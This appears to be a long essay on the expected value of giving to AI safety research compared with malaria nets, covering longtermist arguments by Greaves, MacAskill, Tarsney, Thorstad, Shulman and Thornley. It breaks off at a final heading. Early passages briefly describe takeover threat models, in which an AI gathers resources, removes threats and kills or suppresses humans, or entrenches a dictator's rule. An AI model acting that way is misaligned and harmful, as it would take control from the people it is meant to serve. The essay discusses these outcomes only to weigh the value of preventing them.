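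Greaves and MacAskill's answer is to look for persistent states, which are conditions the world can be expected to stay in for an extremely long time once it enters them. (An earlier draft called them "attractor states".) Suppose the world could soon settle into either of two such states, one much better than the other. Anyone who can make the better one slightly more likely now will have an effect that lasts as long as the state does. Extinction is the clearest example of a persistent state, since humans would almost certainly not evolve again.

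AI could produce others. In a takeover, a system far more capable than people kills or permanently suppresses them as it gathers resources and removes threats to its aims. In what Greaves and MacAskill call entrenchment, an authoritarian government is the first to build such a system and uses it to dominate the world. AI police prevent rebellions, an AI army removes the chance of a coup, and before the ruler dies he hands control to an AI successor that shares his goals. Human dictatorships have weakened when the dictator aged or his guards changed sides, but an AI ruler could copy itself indefinitely and watch everyone.

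Many people might live under such a government, and AI systems with experiences of their own might settle the stars for it. Reducing the chance of this outcome makes future lives better without increasing their number, so a donor can value it without believing that extra happy people make the world better, or that the future will be good on balance. Greaves and MacAskill admit that this argument doesn't work on some person-affecting views, under which we can't compare two futures that contain different people, but they find those views implausible for that reason.

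This makes their case for AI safety more robust than their case for stopping asteroids, but it fits poorly with the restricted estimate, which assigns zero probability to conscious AI. Without conscious AI, a takeover that kills everyone is extinction, and its badness again depends on the value of the people who would have lived. The badness is independent of that value only in futures where people live on under a bad ruler. A donor who rejects the total view should therefore count only the danger from those futures, and nobody has a good estimate of how large it is.

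### How good a future we would get

MacAskill has since argued that longtermists think too much about survival. *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) separates the chance of avoiding a catastrophe this century, which it calls Surviving, from the value of the future if we do avoid one, which it calls Flourishing. *The basic case for better futures* (MacAskill and Trammell 2025) uses a simple model in which the expected value of the future is roughly the product of the two.

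MacAskill puts our chance of survival at roughly 80% and expects a surviving future to be only roughly 10% as good as the best we could feasibly get. The expected value is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the best. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Leaving the risk alone and making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Even raising the quality of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing the risk.

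The ratio can be written as

(chance of survival ÷ chance of catastrophe) × (value missing ÷ value achieved)

which here is (0.8 ÷ 0.2) × (0.9 ÷ 0.1) = 4 × 9 = 36. With a 99% chance of survival and a future only 1% as good as it could be, it is 99 × 99, or nearly 10,000. But somebody who expects the future to reach 90% of its potential gets 4 × 1/9, or less than a half, and should care more about survival. So most of the disagreement is about how far short a surviving civilisation would fall.

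The 10% is less gloomy than it looks because the 100% is a very high standard. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) define the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. MacAskill thinks a society like ours without its worst faults, and with plenty of whatever we now want, might still fall far below that. A future could therefore be wonderful by our standards and score badly. Many people would settle for such a future and would see little value in most of the remaining 72 points.

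MacAskill also borrows an argument from the economist Philip Trammell. A donor who prevents a catastrophe saves a world that came close to destroying itself. Such a world is probably badly coordinated, so its future is likely to be worse than average, which lowers the value of preventing the catastrophe.

The figure of 36 measures the size of two problems, but not how much $100 would help with either. MacAskill considers this the strongest objection to his view, and claims only that work on Flourishing has roughly the same priority as work on Surviving. His suggestions include preventing small groups from seizing power, giving AI good values as well as making it accept correction, and deciding early what rights digital beings should have. Some of this is technical safety research, but much of it is policy.

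A commenter on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, an online discussion of the series, doubts that humanity would survive without also flourishing. He expects a nearly ideal future if researchers work out how to make AI do what we want, and expects everyone to die if they fail. But a system that reliably does what its owner intends is what an authoritarian ruler would need to entrench their power, so the research could succeed technically and still leave most people with a poor future.

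### Very small chances

A gift of $100 to malaria nets has about one chance in forty of saving a life. By Greaves and MacAskill's figures, the same gift to AI safety has one chance in a trillion of preventing a catastrophe. Many people who are otherwise happy to use expected value feel that something has gone wrong when the choice depends on so small a chance.

Bostrom's story of Pascal's mugging is the best-known version of this worry. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring him an enormous reward the next day. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, but the mugger can keep raising the reward until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Greaves and MacAskill give another example, a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The second option saves a million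 people in expectation, a thousand times as many as the first, but someone who chooses it will almost certainly save no one and let a thousand people die.

Philosophers call a theory that recommends such choices fanatical. Greaves and MacAskill consider this one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail, but they think the drawbacks of avoiding fanaticism may be too great. They rely on a result by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. In their example, a person can exchange a certain benefit for a 99% chance of a prize ten times as large. Most people who care about saving lives would accept. She then gets a series of further offers, each multiplying the chance by 0.99 and the prize by ten. After about 2,750 steps, the chance is one in a trillion. If she accepts every step and her preferences are consistent, she must prefer the last gamble to the certain benefit. To avoid that, she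 has to refuse a very slightly lower chance of winning at some step, however much larger the prize becomes. It's hard to see what could justify refusing at any particular step.

Greaves and MacAskill also deny that the chances are always so small. They estimate that a billion dollars would have one chance in 100,000 of averting an AI catastrophe. People wear helmets and seat belts to guard against a one-in-a-million risk of death, roughly the risk of cycling 35 miles or driving 500, and this isn't considered fanatical. For an individual who gives $10,000, though, the chance falls to one in ten billion, and they concede that few everyday decisions involve comparable odds.

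This reply works better for the restricted estimate than for the larger ones. With 10¹⁴ people on Earth, the only small probability is the chance that the money makes the difference. The low estimate can also depend on a one-in-a-billion chance that people settle the Solar System. The chance that they do and that the money makes the difference is then 1 in 100 trillion, even for a billion dollars. A donor who dislikes tiny chances should ignore the table's figures of a trillion and a million lives and consider only the figure of 100.

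She might also treat any chance below one in a million as zero. But then a foundation that gave a billion dollars would have a good reason to do so, while 100,000 people who gave $10,000 each to the same projects would have none. That seems wrong, because the same research would get done. For a large funder, the objection has little force against the restricted estimate. A small donor can reasonably think of her gift as part of a large one, provided that other people give the rest.

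### Not knowing what the effects will be

Even a trip to the shops probably changes who is born, by delaying somebody in traffic, and so changes the far future. Over many centuries, these effects may be far larger than any the shopper could foresee. Greaves has argued that we can usually ignore them because we have no more reason to expect good effects from going than from staying at home, so they cancel out in expectation.

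Someone who funds AI safety is in a different position, since she has a particular effect in mind. Greaves and MacAskill say it would be too pessimistic to think the work is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. They are probably right, but the value of the gift depends on how far the benefit exceeds the harm. If a billion dollars prevented 1% of catastrophes but caused nine-tenths as many new ones, for example by helping companies build dangerous systems sooner, the net reduction would be 0.1% and the gift would be worth a tenth as much. On the restricted estimate, it would still be worth 10 lives. If the harm and the benefit were equal, it would be worth nothing, however large the future is.

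Greaves and MacAskill raise a more troubling objection to their own view. A longtermist in the Middle Ages would not have thought of bringing the scientific revolution forward, and might well have paid to spread Christianity, perhaps by force. We may be missing something equally important. They reply that a donor can include a category for everything she hasn't thought of and still act sensibly on what she knows. This defends her against the charge of being irrational, but the medieval donor could have said the same, and it doesn't make her gift any more likely to help.

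One response to such ignorance is for a donor to use a range of probabilities instead of a single number, and to call one gift better than another only if it comes out ahead on all of them. Mogensen has developed a version of the objection along these lines. If the donor's range includes the view that safety research does slightly more harm than good, she can't call either AI safety or nets the better gift. Greaves and MacAskill answer that no reasonable range would include a value as low as 0.001 lives per $100, though they are less sure of this than they are about a single best estimate. They offer little argument for this answer, and people who study AI closely disagree about whether particular kinds of safety work help. A range that leaves out the sceptics' views is narrower than the evidence allows.

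Other donors prefer known odds. In a well-known experiment, one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour they have to bet on. Bed nets are like the first urn, and AI safety is like the second. Greaves and MacAskill think this preference is irrational, but their stronger reply is that an altruist should care about how uncertain the world's prospects are, and the danger from AI makes them uncertain whether or not she gives. Avoiding AI safety makes the effect of her own donation more predictable, but it doesn't reduce that danger.

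Bed nets also have unknown long-run effects, through the descendants of the children they save. Greaves and MacAskill think it would be a suspicious coincidence if the best way to prevent deaths now were also the best way to improve the far future. So cluelessness about long-run effects doesn't favor nets unless the donor counts only the effects she can foresee.

A donor who is unsure can also pay for research into which projects work, or invest the money and give it later. Greaves and MacAskill point out that these options could allow their argument to hold even if nothing available today were better than nets. But waiting makes little sense for a donor who expects the danger from AI within the next ten years.

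### If the effects fade

Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, compares a gift that reduces existential risk with one that helps people now. He models washing out as a fixed yearly chance, *r*, that some later event cancels the difference the first gift made, such as another disaster that wipes out humanity anyway. On average the effect lasts 1/*r* years, or 100 years if *r* is 1%.

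In Tarsney's steady state model, humanity stays much as it is now, so the value of the gift is proportional to how long its effect lasts. By Greaves and MacAskill's figures, a gift of $100 lowers the risk by one in a trillion, and about 100 million people are born each year. Each year that the effect lasts is therefore worth 10⁻¹² × 10⁸ = 0.0001 lives.

| Yearly chance that the effect is cancelled | Average duration | Value of $100 for AI safety |
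|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 0.01 lives |
| 0.4% | 250 years | 0.025 lives (the same as nets) |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 0.1 lives |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 1 life |
| 0.0001% | 1 million years | 100 lives |

The last row repeats the restricted estimate. On these figures, AI safety needs to make a difference for only 250 years to match the nets, far less than a million. But the 250 years depend on the guess that a billion dollars prevents 1% of catastrophes. If it prevents 0.01%, the effect has to last 25,000 years. Tarsney chooses assumptions that are unfavourable to longtermism, including about how easily people can reduce existential risk. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper explains that he wants to test longtermism against the strongest version of the objection.

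His other model, cubic growth, supposes that people eventually settle other star systems. If they spread at a steady speed, the space they occupy grows with the cube of time, and so does the number of people it can support. The total value is then proportional to 1/*r*⁴, so halving *r* multiplies the value of the gift by sixteen, rather than by two as in the steady state model. A small chance that humanity will settle other star systems can therefore outweigh everything else in the calculation.

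Tarsney's verdict is mixed. He finds that the case for longtermism looks robust for someone who simply maximises expected value and doesn't mind relying on minuscule chances of astronomical benefits. On some plausible views about the world, though, it relies heavily on those chances. A small example shows why. Suppose a donor is 99% sure that *r* is 1% a year, and gives a 1% chance to its being one in a million. The expected duration of her effect is

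0.99 × 100 years + 0.01 × 1,000,000 years ≈ 10,100 years

On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, her $100 is then worth about one life, forty times as much as the nets. Almost all of that value comes from the favourable case, to which she gives only a 1% chance. If she ignores that case, the gift is worth 0.01 lives and she should buy nets. But she has no good reason to ignore it, because a 1% chance is too large to be Pascalian, and people routinely insure their houses against smaller risks. She would have a better reason if the chance were one in a billion, as it can be in the low estimate.

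## The same calculation if humanity stays in danger

People who give to AI safety research usually think the world has become dangerous. In Tarsney's steady state model, that belief can weaken their case, because surviving one disaster gains little time if another is likely to follow soon. Thorstad (2023) makes this a general objection in *High risk, low reward*, arguing that the higher the risk of extinction in every future century, the less valuable it is to survive this one. He accepts expected value and the total view, so he disagrees with Greaves and MacAskill only about how much future there is to save.

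### What it is worth to survive one century

Thorstad's simplest model, which he takes from the philosopher Toby Ord, gives every century of human life the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. A century counts only if humanity gets through it. The expected value of the future is then

v(1−r) + v(1−r)² + v(1−r)³ + … = v(1−r)/r

The whole future is worth four centuries like this one if the risk stays at 20% a century, and nearly a thousand if it stays at 0.1%.

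If humanity survives the present century, it gains that century and then faces the same kind of future again:

v + v(1−r)/r = v/r

Suppose research cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1−*f*)*r*. The chance of survival rises by *f·r*, and the gain is

f·r × v/r = f·v

The size of the risk cancels out of the calculation. Halving a 20% risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of gaining five centuries, and halving a 2% risk adds one point to the chance of gaining fifty, so each is worth half a century. Even removing all of this century's risk would add only one century's worth of value.

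Greaves and MacAskill describe their $100 gift as cutting the risk by a fixed amount, one in a trillion. In Thorstad's formula, the value of such a cut is its size times v/r, so it is worth less when the risk r is higher. His formula can be applied to their figures, though the calculation here is not his. At ten billion lives a century, the gift is worth 10⁻¹² × 10¹⁰ ÷ r, or 0.01/r lives.

| Risk in every century | Centuries gained by surviving this one | Value of $100 for AI safety | Compared with nets (0.025 lives) |
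|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 0.05 lives | 2 times as much |
| 1% | 100 | 1 life | 40 times |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 lives | 400 times |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 100 lives | 4,000 times |

The last row is the restricted estimate from the original calculation, so anyone who expects humanity to last a million years is in effect assuming a risk of about 0.01% a century. If the risk is 20% a century, the gift is worth only a two-thousandth as much. It still does about twice as much good as nets, which do better only if the risk is above 40%. But that margin is thin, and it disappears if a billion dollars would prevent 0.5% of AI catastrophes instead of 1%.

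However, few people hold both of the beliefs in the top row, which puts the danger from AI at 0.1% and the total danger at 20%, making AI only a two-hundredth of the total. Most people who fear a 20% risk do so largely because of AI. If a donor attributes half of the 20% to AI and still thinks a billion dollars would prevent 1% of AI catastrophes, her $100 lowers the risk by one in ten billion. That is worth five lives, or 200 times as much as $100 spent on nets.

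On these assumptions, Thorstad's model eliminates the trillions but still leaves AI safety well ahead. This doesn't contradict him, because he disputes only that reducing existential risk has astronomical value and allows that it could still be quite valuable at the present level of spending. But a donor choosing between two charities only needs to know which is better, and under his model bed nets are the better choice only if she also doubts that the research achieves much.

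### Growth and lasting protection

Thorstad then tries to recover the astronomical figures by supposing that later centuries are worth more than this one because they contain more people with better lives. If value grows linearly, so that the tenth century is worth ten times the first, cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth f·v/r. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth f·v(2−r)/r². The table gives the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk, in multiples of the present century's value.

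| Growth in value | Risk 20% | Risk 2% | Risk 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Quadratic | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
| Cubic | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million |

Growth in the value of future centuries makes the gift worth more at every level of risk, but the increase is far larger when the risk is low. With a 20% risk each century, humanity has about an 11% chance of lasting a thousand years, so it will probably never see the most valuable centuries. Cubic growth would still substantially raise the value of the $100 gift at that risk, to about 30 lives even with Greaves and MacAskill's low figure for AI. Thorstad is wary of the cubic model because it requires people to start spreading to other stars soon, and in every direction.

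Research could perhaps also make later centuries safer. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting it by 10% in every century, forever, is worth only five-ninths of a century. Cutting it by 90% is worth 45 centuries, but it is hard to imagine anything done today that would still cut risk by 90% in a million years.

### A short time of perils

Thorstad thinks the best way to defend the astronomical figures is to argue that the danger won't last. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations discover how to destroy themselves before they learn restraint, and that those that survive this "time of perils" become fairly safe. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and expects the risk to fall a lot if humanity grows wiser.

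Suppose the risk is *r* for *N* centuries and then drops to a much lower level, *s*. Someone who cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* gains mainly from the safe period that may follow:

f·r × (1−r)^(N−1) × v(1−s)/s

The first part is the increase in the chance of surviving this century, the second is the chance of getting through the remaining dangerous ones, and the third is the value of the future after that. The dangerous centuries also add a small gain, never more than *f·v*. *High risk, low reward* gives these values for a 10% cut when the risk is 20% during the dangerous period, again measured in centuries like the present one.

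| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Someone with a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, but a long life ahead if she survives, should spend a great deal on surviving it. If she faces the same daily risk for a year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does, and would do better to enjoy the time she has.

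If the dangerous period lasts two centuries, the one-in-a-trillion cut in risk from the $100 gift is worth about 0.8 lives with a later risk of 1% a century, 8 lives with 0.1% and 80 with 0.01%. If it lasts fifty centuries, the cut is worth 0.05 lives in all three cases, the same as if the danger never ended.

### Why the danger might end

Most people who expect a short time of perils also expect advanced AI to end it. In *Comment on 'The discount rate is not zero'*, Shulman (2022) thinks civilisation is more than 50% likely to reach a state in which the risk is close to zero. Wealth and technology would protect people from natural disasters, and cheap detection and sterilisation would stop engineered diseases. AI that does what people intend would block attacks by AI that doesn't. Shulman adds that AI police could enforce a ban on wars with weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

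The assumption of a constant risk also fits AI badly. People will build the first system far more capable than themselves only once, and if it turns out to be safe, that particular danger is over. Ord estimates the risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural causes at one in ten thousand per century. If only these natural risks remained after this century, the $100 gift would be worth 100 lives, the same as the restricted estimate.

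Thorstad examines three other explanations for a fall in risk and finds all of them too weak. The first is that humanity will become wiser. He points out that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so a fully united humanity would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction as such a country has now. That might lower risk a good deal, but by far less than the several orders of magnitude the argument requires. The second comes from models of economic growth, in which richer societies buy more safety.

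The third argument for a short time of perils is that people will settle other planets. This would protect humanity from asteroids, but natural risks make up very little of Ord's one-in-six estimate. Thorstad doubts that a few Martian colonists would defeat a machine able to take control of the Earth. Settlements many light years apart might be safe from one another, but people won't build them for millennia, which is too late to make the time of perils short.

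He sets the AI explanation aside in a footnote because it raises too many questions for one paper. That is reasonable for a philosopher writing about existential risk in general, but it omits the explanation that matters most to a donor to AI safety. She already believes that AI could become powerful enough to kill everyone. If she is right, it doesn't take much more to believe that a safe version could protect everyone.

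But whoever controls the safe system would also have to use it against other dangers, and keep doing so for thousands of centuries. The same system might instead speed up the invention of new weapons, or make people richer without making them safer. Shulman's safe state would last a very long time whether or not it was good, and an AI police force that no rebellion can ever remove is also what Greaves and MacAskill fear in their example of an entrenched dictatorship.

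One commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad's post about the argument, questions whether a fall in risk would be surprising. Our species has survived for about 300,000 years, so the risk can't always have been 20% a century. Anyone who thinks it is that high now already believes in one sudden change, and a second change back doesn't seem much stranger than centuries of unbroken danger. Another commenter replies that risk could also rise and fall repeatedly, or drift, and that a short peril followed by lasting safety is only one possibility among many. Both have a point, and we can't use the history of the species to decide between them because the danger comes from new technologies.

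### Three more corrections

Thorstad argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024) that three common mistakes inflate estimates of the value of reducing existential risk. The figures here come from his earlier working paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023).

The first mistake is to confuse the risk in one century with the risk over the whole future. In a paper written after *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom supposes that a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, which makes 10¹⁶ lives. He concludes that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. But humanity has even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long only if the risk per century is no more than about two in a million. This seemingly tiny cut therefore assumes a risk about 100,000 times lower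 than the 15–20% many longtermists give for this century. The criticism is fair to make of anyone who expects the risk to stay high, but someone who expects it to fall anyway can still multiply a small cut now by the number of lives in a long future.

The second is to ignore background risk, which is the risk from every danger a project does not address. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost of saving a year of life by spending $250 billion on protection against biological threats. They assumed the money would remove 1% of the biological risk, and that Earth would have a population of ten billion for a million years if those threats did not end humanity. Thorstad adds a total risk of 20% a century, and then assumes the money reduces the risk only in this century. The table gives results for two of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's three estimates of the biological risk.

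| Chance of a biological catastrophe per century | Original cost per year of life | With 20% total risk | If the money helps only this century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 2% | $0.13 to $5 | $50 to $200 | $250 to $1,000 |
| 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |

Thorstad estimates that the best global health charities can add a year of life for about $100. The original estimates are all lower than that, and those in the last column are all higher. Reducing biological threats looks so expensive in the second row because they make up a very small part of the 20%. In Thorstad's formula, the value of removing a given fraction of one danger is proportional to that danger's share of the total, so the estimated value of AI safety falls much less if AI is the main threat.

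The third mistake is to count the people a planet could support instead of the people who are likely to be born. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if birth rates settle at about 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever live, even without a catastrophe. Cutting the risk to them by one in a trillion saves an expected 0.02 to 0.03 lives, about the same as $100 spent on nets. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% instead of 0.1%, the gift saves an expected 2 to 3 lives.

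Some people expect groups with large families to reverse the decline. Thorstad answers that birth rates are falling quickly in those groups too, and that their descendants may not keep their customs. He concedes that digital minds designed to multiply could do so far more readily than humans.

He also changes Tarsney's model of space settlement, in which people spread at a tenth of the speed of light. In Tarsney's version, a longtermist gift does more good than a gift to global health if the risk of extinction is below about 1.3% a century. If settlers instead spend a thousand years building up each new planet before moving five light years further on, the risk has to be below about 0.15% a century.

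### Is a small chance of safety enough?

Few longtermists have answered Thorstad formally. One participant in the online thread *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David* says that most people who had been working on the case for longtermism had moved on by the time a reply seemed worthwhile, mainly because fast progress in AI had convinced them to work on AI directly. Those who have replied mostly say that a donor needn't think a safe future is likely.

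The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell puts this in terms of expected value, in a passage that Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, quotes. Even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high in expectation. Suppose a donor is 99% sure that the risk will stay at 20% forever, and gives a 1% chance to two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01%. Her $100 is then worth

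0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 80 ≈ 0.85 lives

which is 34 times as much as nets, nearly all of it from the unlikely case.

Uncertainty about how high a constant risk is has a similar effect, as in Tarsney's model. *Extinction risk and longtermism* (2024), another reply to Thorstad, starts from the economist Nicholas Stern's figure of 0.1% a year and Yew-Kwang Ng's view that this is at least ten times too high. If 0.1% and 0.01% a year are equally credible, the gift is worth 0.55 lives, the average of 0.1 and 1. Averaging the two risks first would give only 0.18. Shulman makes the same point, citing the economist Martin Weitzman. Over long periods the lowest plausible risk matters most, because humanity is unlikely to last that long if the risk is higher.

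Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, uses much larger numbers, starting from 10⁵² future people. The blogger gives a 10% chance that near-zero risk is possible and a 10% chance that nothing else kills us before we reach it. Together these divide the value of preventing extinction by 100, which hardly matters when the starting number is so large. A commenter replies that the case now requires many more assumptions than it used to, including that AI can remove every other risk, and that this makes it less attractive to funders.

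Thorstad calls this move "the nontrivial probability gambit". In his view, the versions of the time of perils that produce very high values combine four claims: the risk is now 10–20% a century, it will fall within a few centuries, it will fall by four or five orders of magnitude, and it will then stay low for perhaps a million years. He sees no reason to start by giving all four together a 1% chance. Anyone can invent a future with enormous stakes, such as one in which a dictator tortures everybody for a very long time, and nobody thinks such a story deserves a 1% chance until someone refutes it.

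Yetter-Chappell answered in the comments that his 1% was only an illustration of how expected value works. Thorstad's paper had called the arguments for a time of perils inconclusive, but Yetter-Chappell is right that an inconclusive argument can still leave a chance large enough to matter. He also thinks the time of perils is far more credible than the dictator. That seems correct for AI safety, since Shulman at least describes how the risk would fall. But neither of them has shown whether the probability should be 10%, 1% or one in 10,000, and at one in 10,000 the time of perils adds only 0.008 lives to the $100 gift.

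Thorstad's other answer is that longtermists can make this reply only a limited number of times. Each unlikely assumption lowers their estimate by some orders of magnitude, and he plans to keep pressing for further reductions, a strategy he calls "shedding zeroes". On the restricted estimate, AI safety is 4,000 times as good as nets, so a reduction of four orders of magnitude would put nets ahead. A 1% chance of a time of perils accounts for two of them. If the research is also a tenth as effective as Greaves and MacAskill guess, and there is only a one in ten chance that the population holds up, nets come out ahead.

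Their main estimate is more than ten trillion times larger than required, but a donor who relies on it is again depending on very small chances of settling space. She can more safely recover a factor of 100 by putting the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, as the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey did, instead of 0.1%.

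## What a government should pay to protect its own citizens

Thorstad and the longtermists he criticises disagree about how many people will live after us. A government can act without settling this. If AI, war or an engineered disease could kill its citizens in the next decade or two, it can ask how much those citizens would pay to be safer, as it already does before rebuilding a dangerous junction. Several recent calculations use this approach and give no weight to future generations in their main case. All of them imply that governments should spend far more than they do now, but some of the figures are much sounder than others.

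### How to price a small risk

Government economists measure how much people will pay for a slightly lower risk of dying. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to cut their risk of death this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. That $10 million is called the value of a statistical life, or VSL, though it isn't a price on any particular person's life.

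Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes two ways to estimate the value of a statistical life. Economists can ask a representative sample of people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or they can infer it from what people do. For example, people buy smoke alarms and bike helmets, and employers have to offer more to workers who service nuclear reactors or fly new planes. American agencies rely mainly on the extra pay in dangerous jobs, while European agencies tend to use surveys. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

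American agencies also discount later benefits by 2% to 7% a year, partly because money spent now could have earned a return elsewhere and partly because people are impatient. At 7%, preventing a death ten years from now counts for about half as much as preventing one today.

### A ten-year programme

Shulman and Thornley start with Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If these are independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or 17%. Spread evenly over the century, that is about 1.85% per decade. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and the world population should stay below 9 billion until 2035. An American's chance of dying in one over the next ten years is therefore about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of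 dying in a car accident.

The estimate for AI fits this calculation least well. Ord's 10% covers every kind of existential catastrophe that AI could cause, but Shulman and Thornley treat all of it as the risk of mass death.

They then list things the US government could do about these dangers and add up the cost for ten years.

| Part of the programme | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Pandemic and biological defence, at the level of the Biden administration's 2023 budget request | $176.4 billion |
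| A network that monitors waterways and wastewater for new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Measures against nuclear war | up to $10 billion |
| AI safety research and AI governance | up to $10 billion |
| Total | $319.6 billion |

They allow for up to $400 billion, and assume that the whole programme would lower the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans follows in four steps:

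0.1 percentage points × 5/9 ≈ 0.055 percentage points less risk for each American

0.055% × 330 million people = 181,500 lives

181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion

The programme would provide about $1,960 of benefit per American, at a cost of about $1,200 each. Preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would also protect children born between now and then, but about 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who were alive in 2025. Their share of the benefit is worth $517 billion, which alone exceeds the programme's cost.

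Most of the choices in this calculation are cautious. Shulman and Thornley use the lowest VSL in the Department of Transportation's range and the highest discount rate. They also assume that the government pays everything at the start and gets the benefit only at the end. Their best guess is that the programme would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points rather than 0.1. Combining that estimate with the main VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate gives a benefit of $8 trillion, over twenty times the cost.

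The weak part of the argument is the claim that the programme would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. To make it plausible, Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that all fit what we know about ours, and say the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That explains what the claim means but gives little reason to believe it. On the cautious assumptions, the programme breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, which means preventing 1 in 30 of the catastrophes expected this decade. If Ord's estimates are ten times too high, it has to prevent 1 in 3 to break even.

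The case also looks weaker by the standards of medicine. Some analysts judge treatments by their cost per year of healthy life, and an old American rule of thumb sets the limit at $50,000. Shulman and Thornley double this limit to account for inflation and growth, which makes the programme worth $412 billion, barely more than they allow for its cost. At $50,000, the programme as a whole would cost more than it is worth, though they think many of its parts would still be worth funding.

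### What this means for the AI part

About 94% of the itemised cost is for defence against biological threats, the part with the best evidence. Pandemics as bad as Covid-19 happen about once a century, and David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year. That is more than the biological measures cost, so a government could justify them without considering the risk of human extinction.

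No such record exists for AI. But AI safety research is cheap by comparison, so it doesn't have to reduce the risk much to be worth funding. If lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, a $10 billion programme breaks even when it lowers the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. Ord's estimate of a 10% risk this century is roughly 1% per decade, so the programme would have to prevent about 1 in 700 of the AI catastrophes that would otherwise happen in a decade. If the risk is a tenth as large, it would have to prevent about 1 in 70.

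$10 billion of research and policy work could probably do that, because so little has been spent so far. Shulman and Thornley, relying on an estimate for 2020, put world spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI at under $100 million a year. Spending has since grown, but a government can usually expect more for its money from the first serious attempt at a problem than from later ones.

At $400 billion for 181,500 lives, the whole programme costs about $2.2 million per American life. That is much less than a transport department would pay to save a life, but hundreds of times GiveWell's estimate of the cost of saving a child with malaria nets.

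### Why Shulman and Thornley don't ask for more

A longtermist might ask why a government should do only what its own citizens would pay for. If the loss of future generations would be overwhelmingly bad, almost any sacrifice now is worth making for a small reduction in the risk of extinction. Shulman and Thornley suggest that a government acting on this view could pay scientists large salaries to stop working on slightly risky technologies. It could also build underground colonies, permanently cut off from everyone else, whose residents train to rebuild civilisation. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care, parks and sport.

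Citizens would vote such a government out. Shulman and Thornley call the policy democratically unacceptable, meaning no democratic government could adopt and sustain it. They also object morally to governments imposing policies that most citizens reject. Cost-benefit analysis avoids the problem because it starts from what citizens are willing to pay. American agencies already have to use it for major regulations.

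They think longtermists would lose little by accepting this limit. The best ways to prevent extinction, such as AI safety research and early detection of new diseases, are also good ways to save lives in the next few years, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis would already justify funding them. The remaining measures would be expensive and would reduce the risk by less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered disease escapes, and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilisation, so the total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories that halved the first chance would cut the total by half a percentage point, as would a detection network that halved the second. But once the network exists, safer laboratories would cut the total by only a quarter of a point.

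Cost-benefit analysis works well for projects that a government can buy. It works less well for a long pause in AI development, which might reduce the danger more than any research programme but could deprive the present generation of new medicines and a great deal of income. The analysis could reject a pause that a longtermist would insist on, and the risk might then be much higher than it would have been with the pause.

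### Jones's optimum

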